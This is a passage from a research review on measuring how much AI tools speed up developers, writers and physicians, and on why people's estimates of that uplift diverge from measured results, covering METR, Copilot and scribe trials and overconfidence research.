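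A trial with only one set task has to compare people who use AI with people who don't. With two tasks, the researcher could have half the participants use AI on the first and the other half use it on the second. Everyone would then work both with and without AI, and could estimate afterwards how much AI had helped. The researcher could compare those estimates with the measured difference.

**Short, intensive trials.** People who would refuse to give up AI for half their work over several months may agree to go without it for a few days. METR suggests that shorter trials, perhaps with higher pay, would make participants more likely to follow the rules. These trials can still use real tasks and assign each one at random, which keeps them closest to the original design. The main drawback is that a few days is too short for research projects that take weeks. Developers might also still put off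 the most painful tasks until the trial is over.

If a trial randomises whole developers, each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers have less reason to withhold particular tasks, because they already know which condition will apply to all of them. But anyone who joins risks losing AI altogether, so the most enthusiastic users have even more reason to stay away. The comparison is also much less precise, because differences in speed between people no longer cancel out.

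For example, suppose a trial has 57 developers and about half of them use AI. Some people are naturally faster or take on shorter tasks, so suppose the developers' average log times have a standard deviation of 0.5, which means a fairly slow developer takes about 1.6 times as long as a typical one. A simple comparison of the two groups would then have a margin of error of about 0.26 in log time. Any result between 23% less time and 30% more would be indistinguishable from no effect, however many tasks each person did. Measuring everyone's speed before the trial would reduce this problem.

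This design is also a poor way to measure the perception gap. People in the group without AI can forecast how much it would help, but they have no experience from the trial to look back on.

All three designs still need people to work without AI, and that baseline may be changing. Becker and colleagues noted that developers' unaided skills could weaken as they rely more on AI. A trial might then find a large speedup partly because people had become slower without it. That measurement would be accurate for someone deciding whether to take AI away now, but it would overstate how much more people produce than before they had AI.

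METR turned to a survey in early 2026, and its list of research updates, *Notes*, includes no third developer trial up to mid-November. At the end of that month, METR published *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot in which nobody had to work without AI. Participants all tried to make the same program for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. Each had eight hours of active working time and was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or a newer Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

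The 1.8x speedup is relative to an older model, Opus 4.6, so it doesn't measure the full uplift from AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast as working by hand on this task, Fable 5 would make them about 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 gave no speedup, Fable 5 would make them 1.8 times as fast. The design suits a company that wants to know how much a new model improves on the one its staff already use. But the pilot used a single task with a clear numerical goal, and Anthropic's staff report that models are weakest on long projects with ambiguous goals, so a newer model's advantage could be quite different on such projects.

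## Reading other trials of coding and writing help

Researchers have run many other trials of whether AI makes people faster or improves their work. They rarely also asked participants how much AI had helped, and some of the answers they did collect can't be compared with the measurements. For example, if a participant agrees that an AI tool is "useful", timing their work can't show whether they overestimate its benefit by 20%.

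Most of the coding trials below used tools from 2022 to 2024, before agents such as Claude Code were common, so their estimates of uplift are out of date. They still show how beliefs about AI's help can differ from measured results, and what to check in a trial before quoting its headline figure.

### A trial in which people underestimated the help

For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers in 2022 to write a small web server in JavaScript. They randomly assigned 45 to use GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as people typed, and 50 to work without it. Thirty-five people in each group finished the task and the survey. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 56% less than the 161 minutes for those without it (confidence interval 21% to 89%).

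Afterwards, the people who had used Copilot estimated that it had raised their productivity by 35% on average. Peng and colleagues compare this with the 56% and call it an underestimate, but the two figures are in different units. Taking 56% less time means working about 2.3 times as fast, while a 35% rise in productivity means working 1.35 times as fast. They also describe the question as asking how much faster people had finished, so some may have answered with the share of time they thought they had saved. If everyone did, they believed they were about 1.5 times as fast. Either way, the task took only 0.6 to 0.7 times as long as their answers imply, whereas the same ratio in METR's first trial was 1.5.

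The apparent underestimate is uncertain, and the participants' beliefs could have been about right. A 35% rise in productivity is the same as taking 26% less time, and both 26% and 35% lie inside the confidence interval for the measured saving.

Peng and colleagues showed the other group a one-minute video of Copilot and asked how much it would have helped them. Their average answer was 35%, the same as that of the people who had just used Copilot for an hour or so. Both groups may therefore have been reporting a general impression of Copilot that had little to do with the task.

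The conditions of the trial also favoured AI. Participants earned $160 if they finished within half an hour and $20 if they took more than two and a half hours. They were done when their code passed twelve tests that they could see from the start, and nobody would have to maintain the code. Participants therefore had good reason to accept any AI suggestion that passed the tests.

### Gains inside large companies

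Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) at Google wanted to test AI on a task closer to ordinary company work. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, they asked 96 Google engineers to add a service for logging messages, starting from ten files of code they had not seen before. Half the engineers used three AI features in Google's own code editor, which completed code, adapted pasted code to its new surroundings, and wrote code from instructions in English. The engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, 16% less than the 114 minutes the others took.

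The trial's headline figure, a 21% saving in time, comes from a regression on log times, like METR's, that also adjusts for each engineer's seniority, daily hours of coding and use of AI tools. By chance, 44% of the AI group coded for at least five hours a day, compared with 28% of the other group, and these engineers were generally faster. When the researchers adjusted only for how well people knew the programming language and the subject, they estimated a saving of 26%. Adjusting for the differences between engineers reduced this to 21%, with a confidence interval from 40% less time to 3% more. The researchers write in the abstract that AI "significantly shortened" the task. The simple comparison between the groups was statistically significant, but the 21% estimate that follows in the abstract was not.

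Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, studied normal work instead of a set task. They combined three experiments in which Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer gave randomly chosen developers access to Copilot in 2022 and 2023. The main outcome was the number of pull requests developers completed each week. A pull request is a finished piece of code submitted for colleagues to review and add to the project. Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more of them, with a standard error of 10.3 points, which implies a confidence interval from about 6% to 46%. The version published in *Management Science* notes that results varied across the three experiments.

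The 26% applies only to people who took up the tool. In the first two weeks at Microsoft, just 8.5% of the developers offered Copilot signed up. The researchers therefore compared everyone who had been offered it with everyone who had not, and scaled up the difference to allow for the people who never used it. For example, if output rises by 10% in a group where 40% of people use the tool, and the tool has no effect on the rest, the gain among users is 25%. A manager who multiplied 26% by the number of licences the company bought would overstate the benefit.

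The results from Google and from these three companies are similar when expressed in the same units. If developers complete 26% more tasks in the same hours, each task takes about 21% less time, which matches Google's estimate. This assumes that the size of a typical pull request did not change. Cui and colleagues think company habits keep the size fairly stable, but METR avoided counting pull requests because their size can change.

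Neither trial can show a perception gap. Paradis and colleagues report results only for time, and the three-company study takes its outcomes from code records, which don't include what developers believed. The three-company study lost a comparison group before METR did. Its experiment at Microsoft ended early, in April 2023, because developers without Copilot had heard about such tools and wanted access.

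### Opinions that changed when activity did not

Butler, Suh and colleagues (2024), in *Dear Diary*, did ask participants for their opinions of AI coding tools. They gave Copilot to randomly chosen engineers at a large software company for three weeks and asked others to avoid such tools. The final groups had 35 and 29 people. On a five-point scale, the Copilot group's average agreement with "I like using AI coding tools" rose from 2.72 to 3.61, and agreement that the tools are useful rose from 2.93 to 3.51. Their trust in the tools did not change significantly.

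Meanwhile, the researchers found no significant effect on the number of pull requests, the amount of code changed or the time spent developing. The data can't show that this was a perception gap, with people coming to like a tool that did nothing for them. If the true effect on code changes was the size estimated, the chance of detecting it was only 6%. A quarter of the Copilot group said they had never used AI tools during the study, and a quarter of the comparison group said they had used them. Many engineers also did little coding in those three weeks because of planning meetings, holidays or support duties.

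The rise in opinions also needs some caution, because the researchers compared each group's answers with its earlier ones. Agreement with "I possess a unique set of technical skills" rose by about the same amount in both groups, so answers could change over three weeks even without Copilot.

The larger problem is that people can find a tool useful without finishing sooner. Participants liked Copilot for writing comments, replacing web searches and suggesting ideas, even when the ideas were wrong. *Beyond the Commit* (2026), a survey of 2,898 engineers, found that 86% were satisfied with Copilot, although about 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. The correlation between satisfaction and reported time saved was only 0.34. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from an experiment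 by Vaithilingam and colleagues (2022). Copilot did not improve completion times or success rates, yet 79% of participants preferred to work with it. That preference was not necessarily a mistake, since people can prefer a tool for reasons other than speed.

### Who pays for the time saved

A programmer might finish sooner with AI but leave behind code that slows down the next person. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Echoes of AI*, a two-phase study run in late 2024 and early 2025. First, developers added a feature to a recipe-search application written in Java, some with AI and some without. The researchers then randomly assigned new developers to extend code from one group or the other, this time without AI.

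In the randomised phase, 75 developers completed the task. Those who received code written with AI took a median of 136 minutes, and the others took 173. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes less to 38 minutes more, so the trial doesn't show which code was faster to work with. The researchers found no significant difference in code quality or in how productive the developers felt. They had wanted 128 people for this phase, and with 75 they had only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The trial gives some reassurance that code written with AI wasn't much harder to maintain, at least for a small task and the tools of 2024.

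People often quote a different figure from the same study, the 31% lower median time among developers who used AI in the first phase, but this comparison was not randomised. To join the AI group, developers had to use AI regularly and, on balance, agree with statements such as "I am more productive when using AI assistants". The regular users with the strongest habit also felt more productive during the task, but the researchers had selected the group partly for that belief and warn that it could have influenced people's answers.

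Even the times were partly self-reported. About half of the participants in the two phases did not finish in one sitting, so the researchers asked for estimates of the time spent and received 67 estimates, to the nearest half hour. Comparing participants' beliefs with these times would therefore partly mean comparing one self-report with another.

Using AI can also harm the user, who may learn less. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 developers complete two short tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write full solutions to both tasks. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the others about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper also gives the difference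 as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, so the size of the gap is unclear.

The similar times may hide some benefit from AI. Participants had to stop after 35 minutes. By then everyone with AI had finished the second task, but four of the 26 people without AI had not. If the researchers had let those four continue, the average time without AI would have been longer.

Shen and Tamkin also asked people how much they had learned. The AI group found the tasks easier but still reported learning less than the group without AI. These reports match the quiz results in direction, but a seven-point scale of learning can't show whether people also judged the size of the difference correctly.

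Burelli and colleagues looked more generally at whether AI weakens the link between how work feels and how well it goes. They had students in Italy and Denmark program both with and without AI, scored the work, and asked about six kinds of workload, such as mental demand and frustration. Only the ratings of physical demand tracked performance without AI but not with it. That is weak support for the idea that AI makes people's sense of their work less reliable, especially since physical demand seems the least relevant of the six to programming.

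Using AI does not always reduce learning, either. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, while those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. Shen and Tamkin saw a similar pattern, but in both trials participants chose how to use AI, so the more curious ones might have learned more anyway.

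### Writing, consulting and medical notes

Noy and Zhang's 2023 experiment with ChatGPT is the best-known early trial of AI help with professional writing. Cui and colleagues list it among the laboratory-style experiments that generally found significant productivity gains, and among those in which less able or less experienced workers gained more.

In another experiment from 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave AI to consultants at Boston Consulting Group. According to Cui and colleagues' summary, productivity rose by 12% to 25% on 18 tasks that resembled the consultants' daily work. The researchers also set a task they had chosen because the AI was bad at it, and consultants with AI gave more wrong answers on it than those without. Whether AI helped the consultants therefore depended on the task, and those who judged it by the first 18 tasks would have had good reason to trust it on the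 other one.

A good piece of writing can also give its author a false idea of what they know. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a 2025 trial by Fan and colleagues with 117 participants, in which ChatGPT improved people's essays but made no detectable difference to how much they learned about the subject. The essay scores alone would have made AI look like a clear success. People with ChatGPT also checked their progress less.

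Some of the best evidence outside coding comes from doctors' notes, because hospital software records how long doctors spend on them. Lobentanzer describes a randomised trial of two AI scribes among 238 physicians at UCLA. The scribes listen to a consultation and draft the notes. One, Nabla, reduced the time spent on notes by 9.5%. The other, DAX, reduced it by 1.7%, which could be due to chance. Microsoft had advertised DAX as saving five minutes per consultation, but that figure may include time saved on tasks other than writing notes.

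Physicians used the scribes in about a third of visits, but the UCLA trial's figures average over everyone who was offered one. If all of Nabla's benefit came from that third of visits, the saving in those visits would be close to 30%. A physician could then correctly report saving 30% when using the scribe, even though the hospital could count on less than 10% overall. Cui and colleagues' 26% is an estimate for people who used the tool, so it is not directly comparable to the UCLA result.

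Another study that Lobentanzer cites, a non-randomised one, followed 252 physicians and recorded both the time they spent on notes and whether they thought a scribe had reduced it. Of these physicians, 86.5% thought it had. Greater use of the scribe was associated with less time on notes, about 30 seconds less per scheduled hour for each additional 10 percentage points of use. But physicians who believed they had saved time were no more likely to have done so than the others. A hospital could have learned from this survey that most physicians felt helped, but could not have used it to identify those who were.

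People can misjudge how much AI helps on average and still have some idea where it helps, as METR's developers did. They can also be roughly right that it helps but have little idea who benefits most.

### The results side by side

The table leaves out the early writing and consulting experiments. A dash means that there is no belief about the effect to compare.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Tools | Measured effect | Believed effect | Direction of error |
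|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelancers | Small web server | Copilot, 2022 | 56% less time | 35% more productive | Underestimate, but could be chance |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 developers at three companies | Normal work | Copilot, 2022–23 | 26% more pull requests among users | – | Unknown |
| Paradis and colleagues | 96 Google engineers | New service in unfamiliar code | Google's internal tools, 2024 | 21% less time, could be chance | – | Unknown |
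| Butler and colleagues | 64 engineers new to Copilot | Normal work | Copilot, by 2024 | No significant change in activity | More useful and likeable than before | Can't be compared |
| Borg and colleagues, first phase (not randomised) | About 75 developers | New feature in a Java application | Code completion and chat, 2024 | 31% lower median time | Strongly habitual users felt more productive | Can't be compared |
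| Borg and colleagues, second phase | 75 developers | Extending the code without AI | None in this phase | No significant difference in time or quality | No significant difference in felt productivity | Can't be compared |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 developers | Unfamiliar Python library | GPT-4o chat | No clear change in time, lower quiz scores | Less learning with AI | Right direction on learning, unknown on speed |
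| UCLA trial | 238 physicians | Medical notes | Two AI scribes | 9.5% and 1.7% less time | – | Unknown |
| Study of scribe use (not randomised) | 252 physicians | Medical notes | AI scribe | About 30 seconds less per hour for each 10 points of use | 86.5% felt they saved time | Beliefs did not track individual savings |
| METR's first trial | 16 open-source developers | Their own projects | Cursor with Claude, early 2025 | 19% more time | 20% less time | Overestimate |

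Only the first and last rows give both a measured change in speed and a belief that can be converted to the same unit. Participants overestimated the benefit in one and underestimated it in the other, so the table gives little support for discounting self-reported uplift by a standard amount. Dividing every claim by 1.5, as METR's first trial might suggest, would have made the estimates in the web-server trial less accurate.

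### Why the measured effects differ

The kind of task seems to explain part of the spread in results. Besides the 56% speedup for a small web server, Borg and colleagues mention a trial at ANZ Bank in which about 100 engineers solved short programming exercises 42% faster with Copilot. The effects were smaller in company code, and METR found a slowdown in large projects that the developers knew well.

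But AI doesn't always help much with short, self-contained tasks. Shen and Tamkin's tasks were as small as any of these, and their assistant could solve them, but some participants spent up to 11 minutes in total composing questions to it. The four people who left all the coding to the AI finished in 19.5 minutes on average, faster than any other group of users, but scored only 39% on the quiz. How people use AI, and what they want from the task besides finishing it, can matter as much as what the AI can do.

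A trial's result also depends on what help the people without AI are given. In a pilot with 20 people, Shen and Tamkin found that AI made participants clearly faster on the same two tasks. Recordings showed that people without AI were getting stuck on ordinary Python syntax unrelated to the new library. The researchers added syntax hints for the main trial and found no clear difference in time. The pilot was small, so chance may have played a part, but it shows how a trial can measure a large uplift because the people without AI lack information that a page of notes would have given them.

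The effect of experience varied between trials. Less experienced developers gained more in the web-server trial and the three-company study. At Google, senior engineers seemed to gain slightly more, though this could be chance. General experience also differs from familiarity with a particular project. Google's engineers were experienced but new to the code, while METR's developers had worked on theirs for years.

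The trials also differ in when a task counts as finished. In the web-server and Google trials, people could stop when the tests passed. METR's developers had to meet the standards of their own projects, including review by colleagues. If AI quickly produces code that works but needs cleaning up, it will look better in trials where passing the tests is enough. Weekly counts of pull requests have a similar weakness. Borg and colleagues note that in the Accenture part of the three-company study, attempts to build the software succeeded less often for developers with Copilot, although the pooled results showed no difference.

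A short trial can also miss problems that appear later. Burelli and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sankaranarayanan that compared people who used AI freely with people who used it under a more structured approach. Both groups were equally productive at first. When they later had to maintain the code without AI, 77% of those who had used AI freely failed, compared with 39% of the others. Borg and colleagues found no such problem, but in their trial a different person took over the code, so the trial did not test how well the original author understood it.

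### Are gaps larger on complex, familiar work?

The table could suggest that people mostly overestimate AI's help on complex work they know well. Lobentanzer attributes the contrast between the web-server trial and METR's to task complexity. *Vibe Coding* conjectures that gains are real on new code and shrink or reverse on mature code, but notes that no study it reviewed was designed to test this.

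Both of these mainly explain measured uplift. The perception gap would grow on complex, familiar work only if people's beliefs did not fall along with the uplift. Beliefs were similar in the two trials that allow a comparison. The freelancers believed their productivity had risen 35%, which is equivalent to taking 26% less time, and METR's developers believed they had saved 20%. The measured effects were 56% less time for the freelancers and 19% more for METR's developers, so almost all of the difference between the two perception gaps came from the measured effects.

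This leaves room for a simpler explanation. Perhaps people in both trials thought AI saved about a quarter of their time, whatever they were working on. They would then underestimate AI where it saved more than that and overestimate it where it saved less. Complexity and familiarity would matter only because they change how much AI helps. This explanation fits well with the freelancers who gave the same estimate after watching a video. The estimate can't be permanently fixed at a quarter, because the technical workers in METR's 2026 survey gave much higher estimates, but people's general opinion of AI could have risen as the tools improved.

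There is also evidence that a large gap does not require complex or familiar work. *The efficiency-gain illusion* covered simple mental tasks, and the forecasts in it were further off than those of METR's developers.

The claim is therefore plausible but unproven. The two coding trials can't settle it because they differ in too many other ways, including the tools, the pay and the people. A better test would have the same developers work on tasks in their own projects and in unfamiliar ones, with AI allowed at random in both. After each task with AI, the developers would estimate how long it would have taken without it. The researchers could see whether the ratio of measured to believed time was higher in the familiar projects. They could also vary the complexity of the tasks separately.

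Such a trial would need to be large. METR's first trial had 246 tasks and a standard error of about 0.079 in log time. If the same number of tasks were split evenly between familiar and unfamiliar projects, the standard error of the difference between the two effects would roughly double, to 0.158. The effects would have to differ by a factor of about 1.36 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Detecting a factor of 1.2 would take around 700 tasks, and more if the developers' estimates were also noisy.

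## Knowing why people misjudge the help they get

Research on overconfidence may explain why beliefs were similar in the web-server trial and METR's first trial, and it covers underestimates as well as overestimates.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

*The trouble with overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three errors that people often lump together. **Overestimation** is thinking you did better than you did, as when someone who is 1.2 times as fast with AI reports being twice as fast. **Overplacement** is wrongly believing you did better than other people, for example that you get more out of AI than your colleagues do. **Overprecision** is being too sure of an estimate, such as insisting that your uplift is between 1.9x and 2.1x when your experience can't rule out 1x or 3x.

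A person can make one of these errors without the others. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), participants tried to spot AI-generated videos. On average, their estimates of their own accuracy were within one percentage point of the truth, but they placed themselves at the 63rd percentile, when the true average was the 50th. Moore and Healy report that people overestimate their performance on hard tasks while believing they did worse than others, and that both errors reverse on easy tasks. Overprecision is more persistent than either of these errors.

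Their explanation, which *Overconfidence* summarises, is that people have imperfect information about how well they have just done. They therefore rely partly on what they expected beforehand:

belief afterwards = expectation + w × (what happened − expectation)

Here w is a number from 0 to 1 that describes how much people learn from the experience. METR's developers shifted their estimates only 4 of the 43 points from their forecast (24% less time) toward the measured result (19% more), so w was about 0.09. If w is usually that low, asking people how much AI helped them mostly reveals what they expected. That could explain why METR's developers overestimated AI's help and the freelancers in the web-server trial seemed to underestimate it. But the freelancers made no forecast, so the evidence for this explanation is only suggestive.

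Another error is the planning fallacy, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in 1979. People underestimate how long a job will take, even when they know that similar jobs overran, because they imagine their plan going well instead of looking at past cases. This doesn't necessarily distort expected uplift, because a developer who underestimates every task by 30%, with or without AI, still gets the ratio between the two times right. The planning fallacy inflates expected uplift only if it is stronger for work with AI. It may be, since people have done many more tasks without AI and have a better idea of how long those take. But the planning fallacy concerns forecasts, so it can't directly explain why people misjudge work they have already finished.

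### Effort and overlooked minutes

AI can make a task easier without making it faster, and people may mistake the reduced effort for saved time. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, AI did not change average completion times but lowered reported effort by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. People who disliked thinking predicted larger time savings from AI. How often people used AI did not predict the size of their error.

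The larger study from the same research group, *The efficiency-gain illusion*, gives a reason to doubt this explanation. If people judged time by effort, they should make similar mistakes about both. Instead, participants misjudged the time only for work with AI and the effort only for work without it. They predicted both without having to do the tasks, so the study can't show whether easy work seems shorter afterwards.

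People may also overlook the time they spend writing prompts, waiting and checking answers. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, participants using AI spent 48.7 seconds per task on prompting and 37.6 seconds on dealing with the response. The prompting alone took longer than other people had predicted the whole task would take. On the easier tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, people took 10 seconds longer with AI than without it.

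Reading the answer can take even longer. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion* included a logic problem that participants expected to finish more than two minutes sooner with AI. They actually took almost two minutes longer with it, and the model's answers tended to be wordy and hard to follow. Waiting for the model took only about three seconds on average across the tasks, though waiting could matter much more with agents that run for an hour. These timings show how people spent their time, but not whether they had overlooked any of it in their predictions. To test that, researchers would have to ask people to predict how long each part would take.

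### Memorable successes and borrowed ideas

Suppose a programmer saves an hour on one task by using AI but loses five minutes on each of 19 others. The programmer has lost 35 minutes overall but may remember only the hour saved. In 1993, Fredrickson and Kahneman found that people's later ratings of film clips depended mostly on particular moments and hardly at all on length. People could judge a month of work in a similar way. This could also explain why Anthropic's staff at first overrated Mythos Preview's research contributions, but that case is an anecdote. Memorable failures could also lead people to underrate AI's help.

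People can also forget which part of the work was the AI's. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), participants produced ideas and developed them into texts, with or without AI, and later tried to recall which had involved AI. When they recognised an idea, they remembered its source 39% of the time. When they had forgotten the source, they guessed 57% of the time that the idea had not come from AI. For the texts, they remembered the source 62% of the time, and when they had forgotten it, they tended to guess AI.

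Taking credit for the AI's ideas should make people underestimate uplift. Suppose a task takes 50 minutes with AI and would take 100 without it. Someone who believes the AI's ideas were their own may think they would have needed only 80 minutes without it, and so report an uplift of 1.6x instead of 2x.

Some experiments suggest that outside help raises people's confidence in themselves. Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, found that people who searched online for explanations rated their own ability to explain things higher than did people who read the same explanations without searching. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, gave AI advice on planning events, such as a dinner party, to a randomly chosen group of their 300 participants.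 The advice raised their confidence in the AI and in themselves. The researchers had removed a key step from the advice, and people who relied on it wrote more detailed plans but often didn't notice the missing step.

AI use does not always make people overconfident in their own ability. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment in which 704 people predicted how many of six test questions they would answer correctly. Every group underestimated its score, by between 0.5 and 0.9 questions, and the groups that had worked with an AI assistant did not differ significantly from the group without one.

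### Believing in AI and wanting to please

In experiments by Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, 2022), participants solved word puzzles, some falsely believing that an AI was helping them. That belief raised their expectations of their own performance, and the effect lasted after they had finished. Objective performance did not differ, according to a later summary by von Felten, Müller and Schöning (*AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, 2026).

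Studies disagree on whether people perform better when they believe an AI is helping them. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same* (2023), people performed better and responded faster with a fake AI, even after the researchers had told them to expect poor results. Von Felten and colleagues had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse, sometimes telling them it was AI-assisted. The students expected to do better with the "AI" mouse, but they performed no better, and afterwards they didn't rate their workload or the mouse's usability differently. The experiment differed from the earlier ones, and 28 people are too few to rule out a small effect, but the results suggest that inflated expectations can disappear once people have done the task.

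If people work faster because they believe they have AI help, the extra speed counts towards measured uplift in any trial where they know they have AI. The belief creates a perception gap only if they feel faster without being faster.

People may also report more help than they believe they got. In a 2012 experiment by Dell and colleagues, people were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer a technology if they thought the interviewer had developed it, even when the alternative was identical. An employee could feel similar pressure if their company sells the AI model or their manager has just paid for it.

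There is little direct evidence of how much social pressure affects reports of time saved. About 95% of respondents to *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025) reported a productivity gain, but the researchers warn that optimism and a wish to give acceptable answers may have influenced these reports. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, found that positive results were more common for perceived productivity than for objective measures. Social pressure could cause that difference, but so could any of the other errors described here, or differences in what the measures cover. Pressure can also lower reports, for example if employees fear that a high figure will lead to layoffs or restrictions on the model.

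The table lists the error that each explanation predicts in self-reported uplift.

| Explanation | Predicted error | Tested on time savings? |
|---|---|---|
| Falling back on expectations | Overestimate where AI helps less than expected, underestimate where it helps more | Fits two coding trials, but no direct test |
| Less effort felt as less time | Overestimate | Partly: researchers measured both, but the errors did not match |
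| Prompting and checking overlooked | Overestimate | Partly: researchers timed these steps, but did not ask for separate predictions |
| Memorable successes | Overestimate | No |
| AI's ideas credited to oneself | Underestimate | No |
| Belief in AI help | Overestimate if people feel faster without being faster | Only on short responses and mouse clicks |
| Pressure to report success | Usually overestimate | No |

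Most of the evidence concerns confidence, memory or the quality of answers. It can suggest why someone would misjudge how much AI helped them over a month of research, but not how large the error would be.

### Smarter but none the wiser

The best-known experiment on self-assessment with AI also measured the quality of answers. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test with help from ChatGPT. Their paper, *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, later appeared in a journal as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*.

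Participants solved 13.0 problems on average, while people who took the same test without AI in an earlier study solved 9.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7. Participants believed they had solved 16.5, an overestimate of 3.5. Their confidence in individual answers was only slightly higher when they were right, averaging 82 out of 100 for correct answers and 77 for wrong ones.

People who rated their technical knowledge of AI more highly overestimated their scores by more, because they gave higher estimates but did not score higher. The correlation was only 0.21, so self-rated technical knowledge accounted for about 4% of the variation in people's errors. Two other parts of AI literacy, critical appraisal and practical use, had no clear relationship with the size of the error. Because participants rated their own literacy, the correlation could partly reflect a general tendency to think well of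 oneself. This result gives a company little reason to distrust its AI experts more than its other staff, or to assume that experts judge their own performance more accurately.

A second study had 452 participants and its own group without AI. It largely repeated the first result, but the overestimate also appeared in the group without AI.

| Group in the second study | Problems solved | Believed | Overestimate |
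|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

In the first study, the general upward bias in people's estimates was about twice as large with AI as in the earlier sample without it. In the second study, the bias was slightly smaller with AI, though not clearly so. Fernandes and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the smaller comparison group. Another possibility is that AI never increased the bias and the participants in the earlier sample differed in some other way.

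To estimate uplift, it is more useful to compare the two rows. AI raised scores by 3.6 problems, and the two groups' estimates of their own scores differed by 3.5. Both groups badly overestimated their scores, but by almost the same amount. People with AI also had less room to overestimate, because they scored closer to the maximum of 20. Still, the result is a reason not to treat overconfidence about one's performance with AI as proof of overconfidence about what AI contributed.

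### How luck can look like a lack of self-knowledge

The Dunning-Kruger effect is the claim that people with little skill overestimate themselves most because they lack the knowledge to see their mistakes. Researchers usually show it by sorting people into groups by test score and comparing each group's average score with its average estimate, but luck can produce the same pattern.

Suppose 100 equally skilled people take a test of 20 questions. They should get 12 right on average, but half are unlucky and score 9, while the other half are lucky and score 15. Nobody can tell how lucky they were, so they all estimate that they scored 12.

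The low scorers now seem to overestimate themselves by 3, and the high scorers seem to underestimate themselves by 3. If everyone is also slightly optimistic and estimates 14, the low scorers are 5 too high and the high scorers only 1 too low. Everyone has the same skill and self-knowledge, but the low scorers appear to be both the least skilled and the worst at judging themselves. If they all took a similar test, both groups would average about 12, because their luck would not carry over. This tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones is called **regression to the mean**.

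Fernandes and colleagues warn that the usual chart can mislead, and they used a statistical model that separates skill from luck. In both studies, they found a Dunning-Kruger pattern when people worked without AI, but no clear sign of one when people used it. People with AI overestimated themselves at every level of skill. Their scores were also closer together, which left less difference between weak and strong performers to detect. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, low scorers were overconfident and high scorers underconfident, so their errors largely cancelled out in the near-perfect average. Some of that pattern may also come from luck.

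The same problem arises when a company compares staff estimates with measured uplift. If it measures only a few tasks per person, the people with the lowest measured uplift will tend to seem to overestimate the most, even if they scored low only because they were assigned harder tasks when using AI. The company can correct for this by sorting people by their results on half of the tasks and calculating the errors in their estimates from the other half.

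### What makes estimates better

**Timed records** leave people with one quantity to judge instead of two. METR's developers kept accurate records and still believed that AI had made them faster, so recording times is not enough. Somebody also has to compare the records of work done with and without AI and show people the result.

**Forecasts made before the task** can help with the other quantity, the time it would have taken without AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, replacing only people's prediction for AI-assisted work with a timed figure removes most of the error:

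| Time without AI | Time with AI | Speed multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted, 99 seconds | Predicted, 43.3 seconds | 2.3x |
| Predicted, 99 seconds | Timed, 86.2 seconds | 1.15x |
| Timed, 93.7 seconds | Timed, 86.2 seconds | 1.09x |

A team could copy the method in the middle row by having people forecast the unaided time before each task and then timing the work with AI. The method relies on forecast errors cancelling out. In the companion study, people underestimated the unaided time for information-processing tasks by about 29 seconds and overestimated it for writing tasks by about 24 seconds. Forecasts for longer projects are also more prone to the planning fallacy. If people forecast too little time without AI, the method will understate uplift.

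The team can check for forecasting error by doing some similar tasks without AI, preferably chosen at random. If these take 1.3 times as long as people forecast, the team should multiply the forecasts for its AI-assisted tasks by 1.3. This requires fewer unaided tasks than a full trial if the forecasting error is fairly stable.

**Feedback on past estimates** seems an obvious remedy, because using AI does not by itself correct people's beliefs about how much it helps. In another part of *The efficiency-gain illusion*, people who had to use AI for two tasks chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, while people who had worked alone chose it for 27.7%. Working alone was faster on the easy tasks, but the people who had used AI were less likely to agree that it was.

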